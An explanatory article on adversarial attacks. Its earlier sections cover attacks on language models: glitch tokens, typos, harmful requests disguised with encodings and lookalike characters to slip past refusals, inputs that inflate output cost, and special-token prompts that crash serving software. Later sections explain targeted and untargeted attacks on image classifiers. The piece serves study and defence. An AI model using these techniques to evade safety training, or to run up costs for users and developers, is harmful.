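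Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the tokenizer's sample included text that OpenAI later left out of the training data, such as the inner workings of shopping sites, game logs and Reddit threads. The string " davidjl" fits this guess. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) suggests that it refers to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. A name repeated that often would easily get its own token, and a developer choosing good training text would have little reason to keep the posts. OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but in June GPT-4 still read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL".

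Users could easily cause a failure with these tokens but had very little control over which failure they got. At the time, ChatGPT's answer of "distribute" was stable over many attempts, so a user could get that word, but getting a different word would have required finding another token that happened to produce it. The substitutes also changed when OpenAI updated the model. ChatGPT first replaced " Smartstocks" with "Followers", then with "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stopped partway through its reply.

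Land and Bartolo replaced chance discovery with a search that works on any model whose weights are public. For models with separate reading embeddings, they look for ones that are unusually close to zero. For models that use the same embeddings to read and write, they start with tokens known to be unused and average their embeddings to get a reference $u$. They then measure how far the direction of each embedding $E_i$ is from it:

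$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

A value near zero is suspicious because training pushes all the never-correct tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and test each one with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. If the model gives the token less than a 1 percent chance on every prompt, they count the token as confirmed. They checked this shortcut on OLMo, a model with public training data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the top 2 percent confirmed 175.

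Every model tested had some confirmed tokens, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The number depended heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset for both, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178 in the main survey. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was not a confirmed token in GPT-2, for which OpenAI built the tokenizer, but it was in GPT-J, a later model by other developers who reused that tokenizer.

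Undertrained tokens are still common in 2026, although the newest figures use a much looser definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of these tests. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 11.9 percent of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, and 19.5 percent of the vocabulary of the much older Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 in its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that difference must come from the tests, since a model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. For 15 to 29 percent of the glitch tokens, depending on the model, counting was the only test the model failed.

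Some of these failures affect ordinary use. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fort awesome" describes a library of icons, but without the space the name becomes a single glitch token and the model describes a game about building forts. Their repair replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, and it fixed 85 percent of them on average. This means the models could usually handle the text, and only the token caused the failure. Removing glitch tokens from the tokenizer works less well, because longer words may be built from them. When the researchers stopped Qwen3.8's tokenizer from forming "rastructure", it could no longer form "Infrastructure" as one token either, and the model began to fail on that word.

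There is less evidence about the strongest closed models because outsiders can't inspect their embeddings. Land and Bartolo found that some suspect tokens confused Claude 2.1, but none they tried confused Claude 3, which seems to have a different tokenizer. GPT-4o also had a new tokenizer, with new faulty tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about endless repetition, and the Opus 5 report describes a different fault involving unfinished messages.

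### Typing errors

A typing error usually changes the tokens too. The tokenizer may have a single token for a correctly spelled word but split the misspelled version into several fragments. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured the effect of typos on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They chose a share of the words in the questions, put one typo in each, and left the instructions unchanged.

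| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These drops are surprisingly large for so few typos. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5 percent of the words had typos, and only 6 more when the share rose to 75 percent. Either a few typos are enough to cause most of the drop, or something else about the altered prompts lowered the scores. GPT-5-thinking-nano writes out its reasoning before it answers. In most cases this reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo, but its accuracy still fell.

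Suresh and colleagues also examined the models' internal states with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes each state as a short list of active features. To make sure that typos were unfamiliar, they trained a small model from scratch on simple, typo-free stories. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split. When every word had a typo, nearly 30 percent more features became active than on clean text. Features that have little to do with the question could plausibly distract a model, but this experiment shows only that they appear.

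Someone who wants any failure needs only a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Suresh and colleagues did not report whether typos can steer a model to a particular wrong option, and their method does not favour one because the typos were random. All three models are small or old by late 2026 standards. The strongest current models are probably less sensitive, though Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that small changes of wording still affect them.

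### Harmful requests in unusual written forms

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) compares breaking a language model with getting a useful answer to a harmful request. The study started with 300 requests that a model should refuse, 50 in each of six categories of harm. A program rewrote each request in six other forms, using changes such as added emojis, lookalike letters, altered spelling, invisible characters and a machine encoding. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each answered all 2,100 prompts once, giving 10,500 responses.

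Most safety tests record only whether the model refused. Maddula sorted the responses into four groups. In "harmful compliance", the model understood the request and gave practical help with it. In a "safe response", it gave no practical help. In a "comprehension failure", it answered something the sender did not ask or claimed that readable text was unreadable. Empty or garbled output counts as "indeterminate".

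| Written form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Emojis added | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Lookalike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% |
| Altered spelling with emojis | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% |
| Mixture of changes | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% |
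| Encoded text | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% |

Each form accounts for 1,500 responses. On plain text, the models misunderstood 4 requests and helped with 343. On encoded text, they misunderstood 984 and helped with 2. Encoding therefore made the models fail far more often, but a sender who wanted help with something harmful would have done better with plain text.

The failures were often fluent. Mistral 7B would write that it had decoded the message and then answer a request that the message did not contain. It responded to a request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*, and to one about breaking into a Wi-Fi network with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. In another case, altered spelling had turned part of a word into the digits 573, and the model responded as if the request were about an image 573 pixels wide.

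Maddula also found that, of the 343 requests that had succeeded in plain text, 299 led to comprehension failures when encoded, 34 to safe responses and 10 to indeterminate output. A test that counted only harmful answers would have recorded a big improvement in safety, even though in most of these cases the model had just failed to understand the request.

Results differed greatly between models. Mistral 7B produced 85 percent of the harmful answers and complied with 91 percent of the plain-text requests. The other four models together gave harmful answers to about 6 percent of the plain-text requests and below 1 percent of those with added emojis, which they nearly always understood and declined. Gemma 2 9B gave safe responses to 83 percent of the encoded requests, but Maddula counts a short refusal as safe even if the model didn't decode the message, so this doesn't show that Gemma could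 read the encoding.

The 65.60 percent rate of comprehension failure may be too high, because another language model assigned most of the labels and, on the hardest forms, chose "comprehension failure" more often than a human checker did. On a random sample of 100 responses from the whole study, the human agreed with 93 of the labels. The study had no harmless requests for comparison, so its results don't show whether the failures reflect a general difficulty with reading encoded text or an effect specific to harmful requests. These limitations are unlikely to reverse a contrast as large as 984 to 2.

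A more serious concern is that the result may not hold for stronger models. The small models were protected mainly by their inability to read the message. A model that decodes the text easily is protected only by its training to refuse. Maddula also used fixed rewriting rules, whereas an adversary could search for a form that a particular model understands but doesn't refuse.

Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4 percent of them. After the repair, which left the text unchanged, the figure fell to 6.1 percent. One or two faulty tokens can leave the rest of a request readable, so the model may still understand it well enough to help. An adversary who wants that help benefits most from an unusual input that disrupts the refusal but leaves the request intact, which is much harder to achieve than confusing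 the model.

### Inputs that inflate computation

A language model performs a round of computation for every token it writes, so an input that triggers a very long answer costs money even if the answer is harmless. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had a fault of this kind. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things measured it that month in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*. A message of only three hyphens drew an average of 1,326 tokens, compared with 34 for the message "hi". Ten identical calls returned between 17 and 4,867 tokens, and the replies included essays, short stories and technical specifications. A message of two hyphens drew a short reply saying that the message looked empty.

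Three hyphens produce a horizontal line in Markdown, a common way of formatting documents, and the model seems to have treated the message as the start of a document to finish. When the blogger sent the first lines of a file header, broken off after the word "post", some replies began with "_id" or "_title", continuing that word. Wang and colleagues' point about training in stages may explain this. Half-finished documents are common in the first stage, when a model learns to continue text, but rare as messages in a conversation.

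Other users found a similar effect with a short message that promised more text below and then stopped. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user could not reproduce the effect in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but did so through the programming interface, with both Opus 5 and the more capable Claude Fable. Another reported that Anthropic had since patched the website.

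A short instruction can prevent the problem. Without one, Opus 5 wrote documents in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls made directly to Anthropic's API. When the blogger added a line saying that the model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote none in 24 calls. With the line "You are a helpful assistant" instead, 9 of 12 calls still produced documents. The samples are small, and Claude itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, but the blogger published the raw responses. Most chat products tell the model that it is chatting with a user, so the risk falls mainly on developers who connect their own software to the model with little or no instruction and pay for whatever it writes.

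An adversary who wants to run up such a developer's bill needs only a long answer, and an input of three hyphens is enough to produce one. The same input gives almost no control over the content of the text. The blogger could influence the subject by sending an unfinished title, but the model still wrote a different document each time. The title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" unexpectedly made the interface block the response in all 12 attempts. The interface blocked no responses when "Blacksmith" replaced "Cartographer" or when the number was removed.

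A malformed prompt can also stop the service. *Token Injection* (2025), a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, described prompts made entirely of special tokens, which normally mark the structure of a conversation. One such prompt could crash the software that runs the model, cutting off all other users.

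## Why some error is always at least as easy to reach as a chosen one

Researchers can compare untargeted and targeted attacks more exactly on image classifiers than on language models, because a classifier has a fixed list of labels and they can measure how far a photograph must change to reach each one. How much harder targeted attacks are depends on where the wrong labels' decision regions lie.

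### The nearest wrong label

Take one classifier, a photograph that it labels correctly, and one way of measuring perturbation size. For each wrong label $j$, let $d(j)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier return $j$. A perturbation causes an error exactly when it produces one of the wrong labels, so the smallest perturbation that causes any error has size

$$d_{\text{any}} = \min_{j} d(j)$$

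$d_{\text{any}}$ is the minimum of $d(j)$ over all wrong labels $j$, so $d_{\text{any}} \le d(j)$ for each of them. This holds for any classifier and any measure of perturbation size. But the inequality compares the smallest perturbations that exist, and an adversary's search may not find them.

Suppose a classifier has four labels, and the smallest perturbation that changes its label for a teapot photograph has size 2 for "vase", 3 for "kettle" and 6 for "traffic light". An adversary who accepts any error needs a perturbation of size 2, the same as one who wants "vase", while one who wants "traffic light" needs size 6. If the target is picked at random from the three wrong labels, the average size needed is about 3.7. With a limit of 2.5 on perturbation size, an untargeted attack can succeed on this photograph, but a targeted one can succeed only if the target is "vase". With a limit of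 7, every attack can succeed and the gap in success rates disappears.

For a collection of photographs, let $p_j$ be the share for which label $j$ is within the limit, and $p_{\text{any}}$ the share for which at least one wrong label is. Then

$$\max_j p_j \;\le\; p_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \sum_j p_j$$

If each of the three wrong labels can be produced from 20 percent of photographs, some error can be produced from between 20 and 60 percent. The figure is 20 percent if the same photographs are vulnerable to all three labels, and 60 percent if no photograph is vulnerable to more than one. With 999 wrong labels, each of which can be produced from 0.1 percent of photographs, the range is 0.1 to 99.9 percent. The number of labels therefore sets only the largest possible gap between the share of photographs vulnerable to some error and the share vulnerable to a chosen one.

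When a classifier has only two labels, causing a chosen error is as easy as causing any error, because each input has only one wrong label. A spam filter, for example, can misclassify a spam message only by marking it as legitimate. With 1,000 labels, the two can be almost equally easy if one wrong label is nearly always much closer to the input than the rest and the adversary wants that one.

### Which errors lie close

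The errors of real classifiers do cluster. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran an untargeted attack on 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist perturbations. On average, the attack changed the labels of 225 out of about 1,000 car photographs. Of these, 135 became "truck", 36 "ship" and only 1 "horse". An even spread would have put 25 in each of the nine wrong labels.

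Most of the confusion went in both directions. On average, 243 cats were misclassified as "dog" and the same number of dogs as "cat". Some of the commonly confused pairs look alike, while others, such as planes and ships, tend to share a background. An adversary who wants the label "truck" and can choose the starting photograph should therefore start with a car.

The vulnerable photographs were also largely the same from one classifier to the next. Two of the 19 classifiers had almost no resistance to the attack. Under attack, the other 17 all got the same 2,471 of the 10,000 test photographs wrong and the same 3,319 right.

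These counts show which wrong labels the attack reached, but it may have been able to reach others. If it got a car labeled "truck", a different change within the limit might have got the car labeled "ship". Schwinn and colleagues suspected that the attack missed some errors because it kept aiming for the same few labels. They designed a new version that added random noise to the classifier's scores during the search, among other changes, so that it would try more labels. It beat the best of three earlier versions on all 19 classifiers, by 13.8 percentage points on one but by less than 2.5 points on each of the others. So for most of these classifiers, the earlier attacks had missed few of the errors that the new version could find.

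### The gap depends on the measure and the attack

To measure $d(j)$, an adversary needs a search that looks for small perturbations as well as successful ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built one by minimising a sum of two terms:

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $t$ is the chosen label and $z_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$. The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is the gap between the highest score and the chosen label's score, which falls to zero once the two are equal. The number $c$ sets the balance between the terms. The search fails if $c$ is too small, because it leaves the photograph nearly unchanged, and it succeeds with a larger perturbation than necessary if $c$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner therefore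 looked for the smallest $c$ that worked.

They tried this method, and versions of it for two other measures of size, on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time. They used 1,000 photographs that it had labelled correctly, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacks succeeded on every photograph, with these average perturbation sizes:

| Measure of size | Any error | Average chosen label | Least likely label |
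|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By this measure, reaching an average chosen label took a perturbation 3 times as large as causing some error did. The ratio was 8.5 when measured by the number of pixels changed, but only 1.5 when measured by the largest single change. How much harder it is to cause a chosen error therefore depends on the measure, even for one classifier and one set of photographs. The gap between the easiest and hardest labels may be somewhat wider than these figures suggest, since Carlini and Wagner estimated both from 100 randomly chosen labels.

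A weak attack can make the gap between causing some error and causing a chosen one look much larger than it is. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, using the direction of change that helps most at the starting point. On the same classifier, it always caused some error, but it reached an average chosen label only 2 percent of the time and never reached the least likely label. A version that takes many small steps reached an average chosen label 99 percent of the time and the least likely label 98 percent of the time.

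This may help explain why researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner describe untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful than targeted ones. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, notes that Kurakin and colleagues found targeted attacks much weaker, and reports the same from new experiments. Carlini and Wagner rank attacks by what a success achieves, and every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, while the others rank attacks by how often they succeed. Both claims can be true because a more demanding goal gives the adversary more control but is harder to reach.

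### Searching for chosen errors to find any error

Carlini and Wagner also note that an untargeted attack is faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result. The slower method follows the formula for $d_{\text{any}}$. Targeting each wrong label can help even when any error would do, because an ordinary untargeted search can easily head in the wrong direction.

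Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain this with a case that has three labels and an input of one number. To put figures on it, suppose the adversary can change the input by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the scores of the wrong labels compare with the score for "teapot" as follows:

$$z_{\text{vase}} - z_{\text{teapot}} = -0.6 + 0.5\,\delta$$

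$$z_{\text{traffic light}} - z_{\text{teapot}} = -0.6 - 0.9\,\delta$$

An untargeted search starts at a random $\delta$ and raises the score of whichever wrong label is higher there. If it starts above zero, that label is "vase", so the search moves up to $\delta = 1$ and stops there, with "vase" still 0.1 behind "teapot". If it starts below zero, the label is "traffic light", which overtakes "teapot" once $\delta$ falls below about −0.67. Each random start has a 50 percent chance of finding an error, and two starts have a 75 percent chance. Running one search for each wrong label always finds an error, because the search for "traffic light" moves down from any starting point.

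When scores are linear, as they are here, the difference between a wrong label's score and the true label's has a constant slope, so a search that follows that slope can't get stuck. But the larger of two such differences can form a valley, and a search that starts on the wrong side of it climbs to the lower end. Gowal and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, running one search per wrong label always finds the worst case, provided the set of allowed perturbations is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

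They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three labels. When an error was possible, an untargeted search with two random starts found one 96.16 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for two targeted searches. When only one of the two wrong labels was within reach, the untargeted search succeeded only 92.39 percent of the time. Untargeted searches are therefore most likely to fail when few wrong labels are within reach, as is typical of a good classifier.

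The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases where the untargeted search does better. In practice, targeted searches usually find more errors on photographs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared the two approaches on classifiers trained to resist attack. They ran one attack method untargeted from five random starts, then targeted it once at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. The targeted runs found more errors in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet photographs. In the most extreme case, a classifier still labelled 48.4 percent of photographs correctly under the untargeted runs, but only 35.9 percent under the targeted ones. With a second attack method, the targeted runs found more errors in 29 of 32 comparisons. Some of this advantage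 may come from making nine runs instead of five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted runs usually did better.

Croce and Hein included targeted searches in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that became a standard test. On CIFAR-10, nine searches cover every wrong label, but on ImageNet they cover only 9 of 999, so the choice of labels matters. The label with the second-highest score isn't always the nearest. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, estimate the distance to each label $j$ as

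$$\hat d(j) = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y\|}$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\nabla z_j$ is the gradient of label $j$'s score, which shows how the score responds to each pixel. The top of the fraction is how far label $j$ trails, and the bottom is how fast it can catch up. If "vase" trails "teapot" by 2 points and can gain 0.5 points per unit of perturbation, it is about 4 units away. "Traffic light" might trail by 6 points but gain 3 per unit, which puts it only 2 units away. For linear classifiers the formula is exact. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed and their method succeeded, by aiming for the labels with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

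Such cases were rare. Their method, MALT, scores the 100 most likely labels in this way and attacks the best nine. It succeeded wherever AutoAttack did and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. The share of photographs that survived was at most 0.07 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack, so AutoAttack missed very few of the errors that MALT could find. Neither attack can show that the surviving photographs are safe, because both might miss the same errors.

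### Concentration of measure

Researchers have also tried to predict the size of the gap from geometry, starting with concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces.

In an image of random static, each colour value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. High and low values mostly cancel out, so the average is very close to 0.5. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and about two thirds of such images have an average within 0.0026 of 0.5. If a classifier calls an image "bright" when its average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, almost any bright image of static can be made dark by lowering each value by less than 1 percent of the range. A 400 × 400 image has 480,000 values, and the typical distance from 0.5 falls to 0.0004.

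The same thing happens with any other set of images that fills at least half of the space of possible images. The share of the space that lies further than a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ from such a set is at most

$$e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}$$

This is about 4 percent at a distance of 1 and less than 4 in a million at a distance of 2, however many values the image has. The longest possible distance between two images grows with resolution, from about 111 at 64 × 64 to about 693 at 400 × 400. A distance of 2 is therefore a smaller change to each pixel at higher resolutions.

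This applies directly to untargeted attacks. If a classifier returns "teapot" for less than half of all possible images, images with other labels fill more than half of the space, so nearly every possible image is close to one of them. Images with one chosen label usually fill much less than half, so the argument needs a further step to cover targeted attacks.

### A bound on the cost of choosing

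Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues supply that step. If the "traffic light" region fills a share $V_0$ of the space, they first widen it to include every image within a distance $\varepsilon_0$, chosen just large enough for the widened region to fill half of the space. Concentration of measure then applies to the widened region, so nearly every image is within $\varepsilon$ of it, and therefore within $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ of the original "traffic light" region.

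To find how large $\varepsilon_0$ must be, suppose the widened region still filled less than half of the space. The remaining images would fill more than half, and the whole original region would lie further than $\varepsilon_0$ from them. But a region that far from half of the space can fill at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon_0^2}$ of it. If this is smaller than $V_0$, there is a contradiction. The extra distance therefore needs to be no more than about

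$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

This distance is about 1.48 for a region that fills a thousandth of the space and about 2.10 for one that fills a millionth. Making the target region a thousand times smaller adds only about 0.6 to the distance, so the ratio of 999 wrong labels to one chosen label is a poor guide to how much harder the chosen label is to reach.

To compare resolutions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the mean squared error $\gamma$, which equals $\varepsilon^2/n$. The sufficient error for a targeted attack, divided by the sufficient error for an untargeted one, is

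$$\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\sqrt{n\gamma}}\right)^2$$

The paper's final formula doubles the term $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{n\gamma}$, but the proof works without the doubling. A $\gamma$ of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. With this $\gamma$ and $V_0 = 1/1000$, the ratio is about 5.5 for 64 × 64 colour images and 1.5 for 400 × 400, and it approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. Each distance is enough for an attack but may be larger than necessary, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

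### Real photographs break the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the photographs in each class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images, with a limit on how densely they are packed. For the ratio to approach 1 with near certainty of success, this limit can't grow too quickly as resolution increases. But nearly all possible images look like static, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space.

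Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked this by fitting a box around the images of each class and writing the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the volume shrank extremely fast. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class from a few hundred originals. But the theorem is informative only if $\lambda$ is below about $\pi\gamma$, which is 0.0003 for the distortion used above. The lowest $\lambda$ for any class was 0.66, about 2,000 times too high, so a more careful estimate is unlikely to make the theorem informative.

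The same measurements also weaken the assumption that each decision region fills at least a fixed share of the space at every resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a non-negligible region. But if all the photographs of a class fit in a box of almost no volume, a classifier could label every one of them correctly with a region just as small. If the regions shrink exponentially as pixels are added, $\varepsilon_0$ grows as fast as $\sqrt{n}$ and the difficulty of choosing a label doesn't vanish.

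The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. The researchers took photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and synthetic images from 10 generators, and reduced each collection to four resolutions. For each collection and resolution, they trained 16 networks, combining four designs with ordinary training or one of three defences, for 192 in total. In each of these 12 settings, they then ran targeted attacks on the network that had best resisted untargeted ones. The table shows how many times as much mean squared error a targeted attack needed as an untargeted one to succeed on 90 percent of images.

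| Images | Target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Average | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Seeds | Hardest | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Dishes | Average | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Dishes | Hardest | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Synthetic images | Average | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Synthetic images | Hardest | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

These ratios use squared distances, so they overstate the difference in how much a typical pixel changes. Without squaring, the perturbation needed to reach an average target was about 1.5 to 2 times as large as the one needed to cause any error, and the perturbation for the hardest target was about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Carlini and Wagner's ratio of 3 for ImageNet was higher, perhaps because that classifier had many more labels.

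The ratio mostly fell as resolution rose. The largest exception was the synthetic images at 400 × 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the perturbations there were so small that numerical noise affected the ratio. Another possible reason is that the most resistant network for the synthetic images had a different design at 400 × 400 than at lower resolutions. The dishes give a cleaner test of the effect of resolution, because the same design and defence were the most resistant at all four resolutions. For the dishes, the average ratio fell with each increase in resolution, though the ratio for the hardest target rose slightly at the last increase.

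Even for the dishes, the theorem describes the trend poorly. If 30 labels had regions of equal size, a targeted attack would need at most about 1.0 more Euclidean distance than an untargeted one at any resolution. The measured difference was about 1.7 at 64 × 64 and 3.2 at 400 × 400. The ratio of targeted to untargeted distance fell only because the untargeted distance grew even faster than this difference. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

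For the dishes at 64 × 64, the typical change per pixel was about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 for any error and 8.5 for an average chosen one. A limit of 5 levels would therefore stop many targeted attacks that a limit of 9 would allow. But 8.5 levels is only about 3 percent of the range, and at 400 × 400 the two figures fall to about 1.9 and 3.1. An adversary with white-box access to an image classifier can thus usually choose the error with a modestly larger change to the image. However, these attacks rely on gradients, and an adversary who sees only the classifier's outputs has to estimate them or take them from another model.

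## How the gap grows when the adversary cannot see inside the model

An adversary who cannot see inside the model can send it many inputs and learn from the outputs (a query attack), or craft inputs on a substitute model and use them against the target (a transfer attack). In both cases, causing a chosen error is usually much harder than causing just any error, though recent methods have narrowed the gap.

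### Learning from the model's outputs

Zheng, Yan and colleagues compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in *BlackboxBench* (2023). When the model returns its confidence scores, a targeted attack can try to close the gap between the highest score and the chosen label's score, as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack does. An untargeted attack tries to close the gap between the true label's score and the highest score of any wrong label.

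Suppose a small change to the teapot photograph raises the model's confidence in "traffic light" from 0.01 to 0.02 percent. An adversary who sees the scores knows the change helped and can build on it. One who sees only the top label gets "teapot" both times and learns almost nothing.

Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that already gets a suitable wrong label and move it towards the teapot photograph, checking that it keeps that label. For an untargeted attack, almost any image that the model doesn't label "teapot" will do. A targeted attack needs one that the model labels "traffic light", and *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack of this kind, assumes that the adversary has at least one such image.

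With ten queries, the adversary can repeatedly halve the straight line between the two images and find where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the line's length. But the image there may be a blend in which the traffic light is still plainly visible. To get closer to the teapot photograph, the adversary has to work out how the edge of the region labelled "traffic light" curves, in a space of about 150,000 colour values for a typical ImageNet classifier. Each query reveals only whether the image is still inside that region. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) notes that this feedback reveals little about the edge early in an attack. Its method uses the outlines in the images to guide the first moves, and it outperformed earlier targeted methods when the adversary had fewer than 1,000 queries.

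Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries per photograph for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, with the same perturbation limits. They set the higher limit because most of the targeted attacks would not have succeeded even once with 10,000 queries. At one query per second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours and 100,000 take more than a day. Because these query limits are not averages, they don't show that causing a chosen error takes ten times as many queries. The targets were also fairly hard, since each was the label ranked in the middle of the model's scores for that photograph.

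Aiming for a particular wrong label can save queries even when any error would do. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) found that untargeted attacks often waste queries by pushing a photograph towards one wrong label and then another. Its method runs an untargeted attack briefly, then aims for whichever wrong label has the highest score. This makes the attack faster, but the adversary still doesn't choose the error, because the model's scores determine the label.

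The best query attacks in *BlackboxBench* also used a substitute model to find promising directions, so they needed fewer queries to the real model. How much this helps depends on how well perturbations carry over between models.

### Errors carry over more easily than chosen labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 photographs that five ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly, altered each one to fool one classifier, and tested it on the other four. With their main untargeted method, 61 to 95 percent of the altered photographs also fooled another classifier, depending on the pair. For targeted attacks, they chose labels far in meaning from the true ones, and with existing methods the other classifiers almost never gave the chosen label.

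Even the untargeted attacks needed large perturbations to transfer well. The typical change per pixel was about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Changes of less than 2 levels fooled the classifier the attack was built against but transferred poorly.

The difference arises partly because a perturbation usually has a weaker effect on a model it wasn't built for. Suppose two classifiers both give the teapot photograph a score of 10 for "teapot", 8 for "vase" and 2 for "traffic light". A perturbation built against the first lowers "teapot" by 5 and raises "traffic light" by 9, so "traffic light" wins with 11. If the perturbation has half as much effect on the second classifier, its scores become 7.5 for "teapot", 8 for "vase" and 6.5 for "traffic light", and it returns "vase". In this example, just over 40 percent of the effect must carry over to cause any error, and just over 67 percent to get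 "traffic light".

Liu and colleagues found that the decision boundaries of different classifiers line up fairly well, so a change that moves a photograph out of one classifier's teapot region will often move it out of another's. This makes sense if the models have learned some of the same fragile patterns. But the photograph's new label may differ from model to model.

*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation, which applies to photographs. Classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of a photograph to recognise what it really shows, but the parts that count as evidence for a false label vary much more between classifiers. In one example, an attack on a classifier called VGG16 concentrated the evidence for "marmoset", a small monkey, in one part of the picture. The attack failed on three other classifiers, which were sensitive to different parts.

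Their solution is to spread evidence for the target throughout the image. They divide it into 16 blocks, and at each step they attack nine randomly chosen blocks along with the whole image. When they built attacks against VGG16 this way, its sensitive area covered 50–65 percent of the other classifiers' sensitive areas, up from 25–38 percent. The average success rate of a basic targeted attack rose from 0.2 to 10.2 percent. This supports their explanation, but about 90 percent of attempts still failed, so the cause they propose can't be the only one.

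### How far targeted transfer has improved

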